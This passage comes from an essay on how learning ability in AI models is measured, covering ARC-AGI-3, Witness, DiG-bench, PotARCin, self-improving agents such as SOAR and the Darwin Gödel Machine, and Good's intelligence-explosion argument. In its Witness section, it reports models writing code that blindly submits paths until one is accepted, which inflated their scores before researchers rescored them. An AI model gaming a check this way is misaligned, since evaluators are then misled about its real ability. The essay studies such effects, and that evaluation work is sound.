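Testing without any harness isn't really possible, because some software has to control how much of the game's history the model receives. momom2 compares the foundation's original refusal to use harnesses with refusing to let models reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's own paper supports the comparison, recounting that researchers first added step-by-step reasoning to a model from outside and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses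 to be built into models too.

The foundation also concedes that a company's model may already be using tools behind its interface, where testers can't see them. A company could raise its official score by moving a harness built specially for ARC-AGI-3 there, and the harness would look like part of a general model. Chollet's rule depends on knowing why a company developed a feature, which testers can judge only for published settings.

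## Whether gains on one learning test carry over to others

A company can prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 in training or through the software behind its interface, and outsiders usually see neither. But they can give the same models a second test that measures the same ability and that developers had no chance to prepare for, then compare the gains. A model that has become better at learning unfamiliar games should improve on both tests, while one prepared mainly for the style of the first test should improve mostly on that test.

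Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) applies this idea to a fixed-domain benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, already had a set of chess puzzles in which a model has to find the best move. It then made 100 similar puzzles from a variant of a well-known game that it won't name. Developers can't generate practice positions for a game they can't identify, so if a model gained 30 points on the chess puzzles and 5 on the mystery game, most of its chess gain would probably come from chess practice. Epoch AI publishes neither the positions nor the models' answers, so outsiders can't judge how similar the two sets are.

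### The Witness games

Guanghan Ning's Witness games are close enough to ARC-AGI-3 to serve as a second test alongside it. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal and submits it. Hidden rules determine which paths the game accepts. A rule might require the path to keep every red cell on its left. When the game rejects a path, it highlights the cells where the path broke a rule, so failed attempts also provide evidence about the rules.

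In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where the official score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. In one game built on common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from this genre of game, though he could not tell from his test what data Anthropic had used.

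Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that a drop on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. He is right that one game is weak evidence. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

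Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in September in *Witness*. They tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each, and each model played every game five times. Software generated the rules and levels, wrote two separate implementations of each rule and compared them on test boards, and discarded any level that random play would win more than 0.4% of the time. These and other filters removed 97% of the candidate levels.

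The scoring follows ARC-AGI-3, and the human move counts come from team members who had not seen the rules. On the headline score, which covers only the first five levels of each game, Opus 5 scored 30.6 and Opus 4.8 scored 22.8. Ning and colleagues don't mention the July score of 43.4, so the set of games or the scoring may have changed in between.

The table compares these results with the official ARC-AGI-3 scores. The figure for Fable 5 is The Decoder's approximate one for Anthropic's Fable-class models.

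| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard conditions | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all twenty levels | Witness games finished, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 | 10 |

On the first five levels, Opus 5 scores about a third higher than Opus 4.8, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it scores twenty times as high. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but scores slightly lower on these levels. These results suggest that the gains carried over poorly. Over all twenty levels, however, Opus 5 scores five times as high as Opus 4.8, and the five models finish in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3. Two unrelated orderings of five models would match once in 120 times, although scores vary enough between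 runs that Fable 5 and Opus 5 could easily have swapped places.

The two Witness scores differ because the early levels teach the rules, while the later ones use larger grids and mainly test path planning under rules the player already knows. Later levels also carry more weight, so the first five contribute only 7% of the twenty-level score. The newer models may therefore have improved more at planning than at finding rules.

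### Finding the rules and reading the board

Another experiment by Ning and colleagues supports the idea that finding rules is the main difficulty on the early levels. They gave models a card stating the true rules of eight public games and compared this with giving them a card of general advice of the same length.

| Model | No card | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
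| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 and Astra solved all five levels in every run. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, hardly improved. Because it couldn't have used the rules even if it had found them, its low score is a poor measure of how well it learns.

The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the format of the board. Witness normally provides a text map with a legend. When Ning and colleagues replaced it with a raw 64-by-64 grid, similar to ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 5's score barely changed, at 30.3, but Opus 4.8's fell to 11.0. Opus 5's lead grew from 8 points to 19, so the scores with the text map had hidden one of its biggest improvements.

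This helps Opus 5's case only a little. Reading raw grids could be a general skill that it learned through broader training, but practice on ARC-like games would teach the same skill. A second test in the same format as the first can't distinguish between these explanations, and one in a very different format may miss a real improvement. Running the second test in both formats, as Ning and colleagues did, at least shows how much of the gain depends on the format.

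Opus 5 may also have been allowed less reasoning than Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra. Ning and colleagues limited its reasoning to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) per reply but ran the other three at maximum effort. Its low Witness scores are therefore rather weak evidence that Anthropic prepared it narrowly.

Starting points and ceilings also affect any comparison of gains. A model that starts at 1.5% can improve its score twentyfold, which is impossible from 22.8% because the scale ends near 100. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for the model on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as earlier leading models. When several models already score 90% on a test, it can't show whether learning has improved greatly, because scores have almost no room to rise.

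### Letting code do the guessing

Models can also take a shortcut on Witness by writing and running code. Ning and colleagues also ran four models with Prime-Agent, a harness that allows this and had scored 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 5's score rose to 68.1 and Opus 4.8's to 59.9, though the researchers completed only two runs per game for these models because Claude's content filter often blocked the task.

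Some of the code used no rule and just submitted one path after another until the game accepted one. Ning and colleagues rescored the runs. They gave no credit for the first level a model won by guessing this way or without looking at the level, or for any level after that. Opus 5's score fell to 55.3 and Opus 4.8's to 37.2. When they counted only levels for which the model itself had typed out the winning path, Opus 5 scored 4.4.

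That last figure is too strict as a measure of understanding, because a model that works out the rule and then writes a program to find a valid path has still learned the rule. A person with a computer might do the same. The middle figure is more useful because it removes most of the blind guessing but still counts solutions found by that kind of program. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 also grows from 8 points to 18 on this figure, so the older model apparently depended more on guessing.

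### What practice on one kind of game teaches

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it trained Opus 5, but researchers can train their own model on hidden-rule games and test what carries over. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 public Witness games whose rules do not appear in the private ones. The model earned a point for each level it solved and a bonus for finishing a game, minus a small penalty for each reply it needed.

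After training, the model's score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also improved on four outside tests, by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The clearest gains were in decoding invented ciphers, from 73.8% to 78.6%, and in choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses, from 86.3% to 88.6%. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did not improve with the same training, even on the games it practised.

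Training taught the larger model much more about acting on a known rule than about discovering one. When given a card with the true rules, an early version of the trained model scored 47.7 on the eight public games that were not in its training set, compared with 10.1 before training. Without a card, it scored 15.9, compared with 8.0 before training.

Practice on one genre produced small gains elsewhere, so a model may be both prepared for the test and better at learning. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and also improved its general learning somewhat. But the experiment used a small model and a few days of training on a single server, so it doesn't show how much would carry over in a frontier model.

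Ning and colleagues have also published the 22 training games and the eight validation games. This lets other researchers repeat the experiment, but it also lets developers prepare for the style of the 17 private games. Replacing the private games with new ones from the same software would guard against leaks but not against this kind of preparation.

### Newly made games

More varied games are harder to prepare for. DiG-bench is a set of 70 text games, written by human experts, with hidden rules and goals. Its designers released 21 and kept the rest private. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes seven tiers of difficulty, with 2 to 34 actions available at each step.

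In August 2026, Opus 5 and Fable 5 did best, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 came third. Only the two Claude models beat anything in the hardest tier, where they scored 20%. Anthropic's models had also done best on ARC-AGI-3 that summer, so this is some evidence that the improvement extended beyond coloured grids. GPT-5.5's result is more surprising, because it had scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The text format or the coding tools may have removed whatever had stopped similar models on that test.

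Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, contrasts the 20% with the 100% that individual humans achieved. But he reports only that at least one person has beaten each game. As with ARC-AGI-3, that doesn't mean an ordinary player would beat them all. He expects AI to match humans on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027.

Developers can eventually prepare for any fixed collection of tests, however varied. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes games made for humans as a scalable and open-ended way to evaluate general intelligence. With a growing supply of games, testers could choose ones that appeared after a model's training ended, and scores on those would be much stronger evidence than scores on an old set.

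All these tests give a system a short time with each game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests learning over a longer period by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. By 1 July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from one play to the next. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came later and may do better. Still, a model can work out a small game within one session and fail to improve with repeated experience, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't establish that a model gets better with practice.

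### Using a rule in more than one way

A gain can also fail to carry over between two uses of the same rule. In the invented ARC puzzle from earlier, the solver had to keep the largest shape and drop it to the bottom. Someone who had understood this could do more than complete the test grid. *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, checks five other uses:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule, which the researchers then test on many new grids.
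- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five answers correct.
- **Constrained generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it, such as one in which the shape has stopped a row too high.
- **Inversion:** look at an output grid and propose an input that would produce it.

The researchers could mark all of this automatically because they had two programs for each puzzle, one that produces new examples and one that applies the correct rule. They tested five models on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. The five models passed all the other uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than their ordinary scores.

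The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, but passed all five uses on 38.6% of the puzzles, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 had an ordinary score of 72.9% but passed all five uses on only 20.6% of the puzzles.

Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that succeeds 85% of the time at each use would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were independent (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed on all five uses. Testing each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when a single use was tested five times. Without constrained generation, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating the same question would also have revealed.

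*PotARCin* also compares models' answers with the rules they state. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer to another question about the same rule, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. But a low figure is to be expected, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The model also answered each question without seeing the program it had written, so it had to infer the rule again and sometimes got it wrong.

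*PotARCin* summarises an earlier study by Beger and colleagues, which found that models solving ConceptARC, a set of ARC-like puzzles, sometimes relied on an unintended shortcut and sometimes found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Under ordinary ARC scoring, a model can therefore get credit for a shortcut that happened to work, or get none for a puzzle it understood because it coloured one cell wrongly.

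The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, which no developer could have seen. On these, every model passed all five uses only 1% to 8% of the time. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong answers that people had made for the new puzzles, compared with 8% for the public ones. Familiarity may have inflated the earlier scores, but the new puzzles are also harder. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The researchers didn't run a formal study of how well people do, so nobody knows yet how far below an ordinary person these scores are.

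### When an ordinary benchmark is enough

The case against fixed-domain benchmarks rests largely on systems built for a single task, such as chess engines. A known game might rank general-purpose models rather well if nobody has specially prepared them for it. *lmgame-Bench* tested 13 models on six popular games and found that the games distinguished between the models and that individual games were related to core language-model abilities. Ning and colleagues cite the same work as showing that practice on Sokoban and Tetris improved a model's performance at other games and at planning tasks.

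Factor analysis is a statistical way to study such relationships. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In its simplest form, with all quantities on a standard scale,

score on test *i* = λ*ᵢ* × shared ability + ability specific to test *i*

The loading, λ, measures how strongly a test correlates with the shared ability. If the specific abilities are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A chess test with a loading of 0.8 and a coding test with a loading of 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.72. A model's chess score would then predict its coding rank fairly well, even though the rules of chess are public.

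But a test's loading on the shared ability depends on which systems took the tests. Stockfish is extremely good at chess but has none of the shared ability, so adding a few dozen chess engines to the sample would ruin the correlation between chess and the other tests. A single heavily prepared language model can also mislead, as when the small Qwen model with extra chess training ranked above GPT-4.1 at chess. The same fixed benchmark can therefore separate systems by shared ability in one group and fail to in another, as ARC-AGI-1 failed once the group included small models trained only on grids.

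The shared ability also may not be learning ability. Larger models usually know more, follow instructions better and make fewer slips, all of which raise scores on most tests. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for base models while their other scores rose, which suggests that learning is partly separate. So a learning test that correlates highly with other tests in one generation of models may still add information in the next.

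### One class of puzzle or many tasks

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' ARC scores with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. The models' rankings also differed across tests of question answering, information extraction and coding. Dhar and colleagues conclude that scores on puzzles like ARC's are a poor guide to practical performance and that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence as a hidden property.

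The disagreement with LMArena is weak evidence against ARC as a test of learning, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. But it counts against treating an ARC score as a summary of everything a model can do. The difference between acquiring skills and performing tasks can determine whether a system counts as a general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which raised the objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, applied rival definitions to the claim that current systems are general intelligences because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the definition based on task performance but not under the one based on acquiring skills.

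Witness and DiG-bench only partly address the one-puzzle objection. They extend the evidence from ARC's games to paths on a grid and to text worlds, but all three tests use small, self-contained games with designed rules. A system that excelled at all of them might still be slow to learn a new job when the instructions are confused and records are missing.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly, as a model's average performance across a broad range of tasks:

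generality = average of *f*(*t*), over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and *Q* describes how often each task comes up. They pair this average with the spread of successes across levels of difficulty, as in the method described earlier. They argue that testing on *n* related tasks tightens the guarantee about future tasks by a factor of about √*n*, so 25 tasks would give a guarantee about five times as tight as a single task would. This holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the future ones. A published benchmark stops being a fair sample once developers start training for it.

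Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view by imagining engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot for only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three, and it succeeds. The second robot is more useful, but its engineer planned for every sport it faced, so its success doesn't show whether it could learn tennis. Measuring that breadth would require testing the robots on tasks chosen after they were finished and counting the practice each one needed.

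## Programs that improve their own solutions

An engineer who prepares a robot for each sport does the robot's learning for it. Some recent AI systems do part of this engineering themselves. Given reversed noughts and crosses, in which completing a line loses, such a system might write a new lookup table of safe moves. The table would be useless for any other game, just like one written by a programmer. But the system could write another table for the next game, so a narrow table isn't evidence that the system is narrow. Whether the table is evidence of general intelligence depends largely on when the system wrote it, what the system learned from, and how much of the work people had already done.

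### Three meanings of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for three different things. The invented ARC puzzle, whose rule is to keep the largest shape and drop it to the bottom, can illustrate them:

1. A system can refine its answer to one task. It writes a program that keeps the green shape, sees the program fail on the second example, and rewrites it to keep the largest shape. It starts the next puzzle no better than before.
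2. A system can improve its solver between tasks. It trains on its attempts at this puzzle, so on the next one it is quicker to consider size.
3. A system can improve its method of improvement. It finds a better way to learn from its attempts, and every later round of training benefits.

Only the third kind is recursive in the strict sense. Suppose a system fails 100 puzzles, and each round of training removes 20% of the remaining failures. Over three rounds, its failures fall to 80, 64 and then 51. If each round also raised the next round's rate by 10 percentage points, they would fall to 80, 56 and then 34. Scores rise in both cases, so a rising score is weak evidence of recursion. Researchers have to compare the system with a copy that improves by a fixed method to detect recursion. AlphaGo Zero's self-play and the loops in which models train on puzzles they invent are both of the second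 kind, because their training procedures are fixed.

### SOAR: learning from failed programs

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe SOAR, a system that solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by writing Python programs. It combines refining answers with improving the solver, and each round has five steps:

1. A language model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle, and a computer runs them on the solved examples.
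2. The model gets another 3,000 attempts to repair promising programs, using a record of which examples each one got wrong.
3. The programs vote on the answer to the test grid, and those that got more of the examples right have more weight. SOAR submits two answers.
4. SOAR turns up to 50 programs per puzzle into training material. It also collects successful repairs.
5. The model trains on this material before the next round.

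The fourth step can use failed programs because a wrong program is always a correct solution to some other puzzle. In the second example of the invented puzzle, a program that keeps the green shape leaves a green cell in the bottom-left corner, but the correct output has a magenta bar on the right. If SOAR replaces the correct output with the one the program produced, it has a new puzzle about green shapes and a program that solves it. On the training puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% without training, 34.7% after training only on correct programs, and 36.5% after training on a relabelled mix of its best and worst programs.

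SOAR first ran several rounds on ARC's 400 public training puzzles, for which it had the answers. It then ran two rounds on the 400 public test puzzles, for which it had only the solved examples. The table gives the share of test puzzles that each of five models solved at each stage.

| Model | Search without training | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
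|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

A vote across all five models solved 52%.

Calling these results "self-improvement" slightly overstates what each model achieved alone. For four of the five models, most of the gain before the test puzzles came when they trained on the other models' attempts as well as their own. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because the pooled attempts also came from more rounds, but a model learning alone clearly improved much less.

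The gains carried over from the training puzzles to the test puzzles. Nobody knows whether they extend beyond ARC, the only benchmark on which Pourcel and colleagues tested SOAR. They also found that the gains shrank with each round, perhaps because the model's programs became too similar.

The model got better at repairing programs as well as writing them, so SOAR improved its way of refining answers. But SOAR could not change how it improved the model. People had decided how to relabel failures, which 50 programs to keep and how to train on them.

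### Poetiq: a verified solver and an undisclosed builder

Poetiq's system has two levels. The lower one is its ARC solver, in which a language model writes a program, and software runs it, checks it against the examples and prompts the model for corrections. The software then combines the results of several runs. This process improves only the answer to the current puzzle, though TechTalks calls it a self-improving loop.

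ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that Poetiq's solver raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. According to The Decoder, the company claims over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with a much cheaper open model. The solver seems to work with several models, though all this evidence comes from ARC benchmarks.

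Poetiq calls the upper level its meta-system. According to *Poetiq Raises $45.8M for AI Meta-System, Surpasses Top LLMs on Industry Benchmark*, a January 2026 press release in Port Arthur News, a client supplies a problem and a few hundred examples. The meta-system then generates an agent specialised in that problem and "recursively improves the agent". Repeatedly improving an agent is the second kind of self-improvement. It would be recursive in the strict sense only if the meta-system also became better at building agents.

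Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025) provides code for reproducing the ARC results. Others can use it to check the finished solver, but not to determine how much of the design came from the meta-system and how much from Poetiq's staff. Puck's *How Poetiq's Six-Person Team Beat Google at AI* reports that six people worked on the project for six months and spent $40,000 on hardware.

ARC Prize describes refinement harnesses like this one as specific to one domain. Poetiq replies that the solver is specialised but the meta-system that built it is general. Both could be right. A good test of whether the meta-system is general would be to give it a few hundred examples of a kind of task that nobody at Poetiq had seen, and have outsiders observe what it builds. The 75% that Poetiq later reported with GPT-5.2 doesn't help answer this, because it is another score on public ARC puzzles.

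Poetiq's claim is at least plausible, because another program has publicly done something similar. *optimize_anything* (2026) started with a ten-line ARC agent that called Gemini 3 Flash once, then had the same model rewrite the agent repeatedly. The final version had more than 300 lines. It guessed the rule, wrote and checked code for it, repaired the code up to twice, and answered directly if the code still failed. The score rose from 32.5% to 89.5% on ARC puzzles that were not used during the rewriting. No person designed those steps, though Gemini's training data may have included similar ARC programs.

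### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run code. Since that software is code, the agent can edit it and then use the new version for its next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own software this way, and it comes closer to strict recursion than SOAR or Poetiq's solver.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one simple agent and repeated the following steps 80 times:

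1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines its record on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

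Zhang and colleagues ran this process separately on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One early agent could view or replace only whole files, but a descendant gained a tool for changing individual lines. Other agents made several attempts and had a second model choose the best.

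The most important comparison is with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version also improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This comparison tests for the third meaning of self-improvement, and the result suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements. A version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, also fell behind, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

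It is still uncertain whether agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score will be, since the benchmark and self-improvement both require coding. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a higher-scoring agent can have lower-scoring descendants. An agent that scores 40% may have descendants that never pass 45%, while one that scores 30% has descendants that reach 55%. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by its whole branch of descendants. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this finding, because two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

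Unlike Poetiq, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other benchmarks.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

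The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot, which is hard to explain as preparation for a particular test. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 points for the agent developed on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues used different models for the two benchmarks, and tuning to a model may account for part of this difference. The gains were fairly general within coding, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them outside it.

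People also fixed several parts in advance, so the agents could not retrain the language model, change the rule for choosing parents, or alter the archive. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Some other systems remove one of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as making the modification procedure editable, which is the third kind of self-improvement by design. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a software problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Editing the procedure may not improve it, so these systems need the same fixed-method comparison.

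### Models that write their own harness

People built the best early harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 by studying failures and rewriting the software. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) contrasts this manual work with agents that diagnose their own failures and patch the software around them. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested how well models do this without human help.

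Each model used a fixed coding tool to write a harness, then played five public games through it. The model received the code, scores and records of play, and revised the code twice. The researchers then tested all three versions on 20 other public games not used for feedback. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for 27 runs in total.

The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games and by 2.80 on the others. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference the harness adaptation gap:

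gap = practice gain − held-out gain = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62

The first versions scored about the same on both sets, 26.1 and 24.5, so the gap appeared during revision. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the average benefit could be zero. Individual runs varied widely. One revision fixed a memory problem and raised the held-out score from 29 to 54. In another run, the two revisions cut costs by three-quarters but halved the score from 44 to 22.

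The models never chose to keep a harness as it was, even when their changes had made it worse. Deploying whichever version did best on the practice games would have produced a held-out gain of 4.53 points, with an interval entirely above zero. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs another test. But it fits what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose archive let it return to an earlier agent after a bad change.

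Building a good harness and improving one also turned out to be different skills. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, but Astra does about as well with ordinary memory features, so a harness could add little. Claude Opus 5's harnesses averaged 40 on the held-out games after two revisions. Lehmann, Vahdati and others had earlier developed a harness called Tycho, which scored 100 with the same model on every public game. The comparison is not equal, because Tycho's developers could use the full public set when choosing a design, but Opus 5 evidently could have played far better than it did with its own harnesses.

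Models did much better when they could revise a harness during the game they were trying to solve. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness that people had built and let the model rewrite its memory, instructions and tools as it played. The models' new tools included one for comparing screens. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on the 25 public games when it could only revise its play, and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. Claude scored 59.3 when it could rewrite only the memory, so changing the instructions and tools also helped.

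These are the best scores within each run, so they overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. The comparison is still fair, because both methods were each allowed 2,000 moves and were scored by the same rules.

In another of their experiments, revising a harness beforehand produced no gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Models revised a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten more, and then used it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision.

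The type of task also affects whether solutions built during a test are better than solutions built before it. On Terminal-Bench, rewriting the harness during a task scored 75.5%, slightly below the 76.9% for simply revising the answer. Making several independent attempts scored 82.0%. A long game gives a new tool many chances to help, and each move provides more feedback. On a short task, much of the apparent benefit of self-improvement may come from having another try.

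### Learning during the test or before it

A system that builds a narrow solver during a test, from the test's own evidence, has shown learning ability. For example, an agent that writes a tool for comparing screens in the middle of an ARC-AGI-3 game gets its evidence from moves that count against its score. The tool may be useless in the next game, as a person's notes on a finished game would be, but this doesn't matter if the agent can start again and produce something suitable for that game.

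The main objection to most of these scores is that they ignore computation. SOAR sees the same few examples of a puzzle as a person does, but it tries 6,000 programs per round, which no person could. A test designer who thinks efficient learning should include efficient thinking would want to count those attempts. Chollet's main formula does not count them, so a system that learns more from the same examples scores higher, however many programs it tries.

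It is harder to decide how much credit a solver deserves if it was built before the test. Suppose the solution to a task contains 1,000 bits of information. A system starts with 100 of them, gains 400 from similar puzzles before the test and gains the last 500 during it. Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, measured here as fractions of the 1,000 bits. If the examiner starts counting before the similar puzzles, the system has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.9. If the examiner starts at the test, both are 0.5. The total is 1 either way, so the formula counts the preparation in both cases. A test that counts only what the system gains during the test gives 0.5, so the system appears to need little more than half the experience it really used.

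SOAR's results allow separate estimates of the two contributions. Training on the public training puzzles, before SOAR worked on the test puzzles, added 14 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on the test puzzles' own examples added another 3 to 5. The second figure may understate the value of that training, which came last, after the easier gains had been made. Still, most of SOAR's improvement came from a kind of preparation that an ARC score does not account for.

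The argument for crediting preparation is that it involved learning, whether by people or by a program. People also take tests after years of schooling, and nobody subtracts that from their scores. If Poetiq's meta-system really built a strong ARC solver from a few hundred examples with little human help, it learned a great deal from them. But in that case, building the solver was the real test of the meta-system, and the later ARC score measured only the solver. To judge the meta-system, an examiner would need to know how many examples it used, what people contributed, and whether it could do the same for an unfamiliar kind of task.

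Human schooling is broader than this preparation. Few people in ARC Prize's studies had spent much of their schooling on coloured-grid puzzles, whereas SOAR and *optimize_anything* prepared on puzzles from the same family as the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent was arguably prepared more broadly, because what it acquired on one benchmark also helped on another that it had never used.

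To test a system that prepares itself, examiners can freeze all of it, including the part that builds solvers, before choosing the tasks. Anything it builds afterwards counts as learning during the test, even if the result is narrow. If a company submits only a finished solver, examiners can measure how well it solves the tasks, but they can't tell from the score whether a person or a program learned how to solve them.

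## Whether a good learner speeds up its own development

A chess engine that gains 500 Elo points gets no better at designing chess engines. But a system that can learn unfamiliar kinds of work might also learn AI research and help build a better learner, which could help build the next one. If so, a high score on a learning-ability test could be an early sign that AI progress is about to speed up, though that conclusion also depends on premises that puzzles and games can't test.

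### Good's argument and its premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

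Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats that conclusion as an open question. Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and he expects an explosion, but he points out that nobody had properly worked out how much a system would gain by investing its intelligence in improving itself. The argument needs at least four premises:

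1. The system can do AI research, or can learn to.
2. The improvements it finds make its successors better at AI research, and not only at something like grid puzzles.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and these returns don't diminish too fast.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, holds the whole process back.

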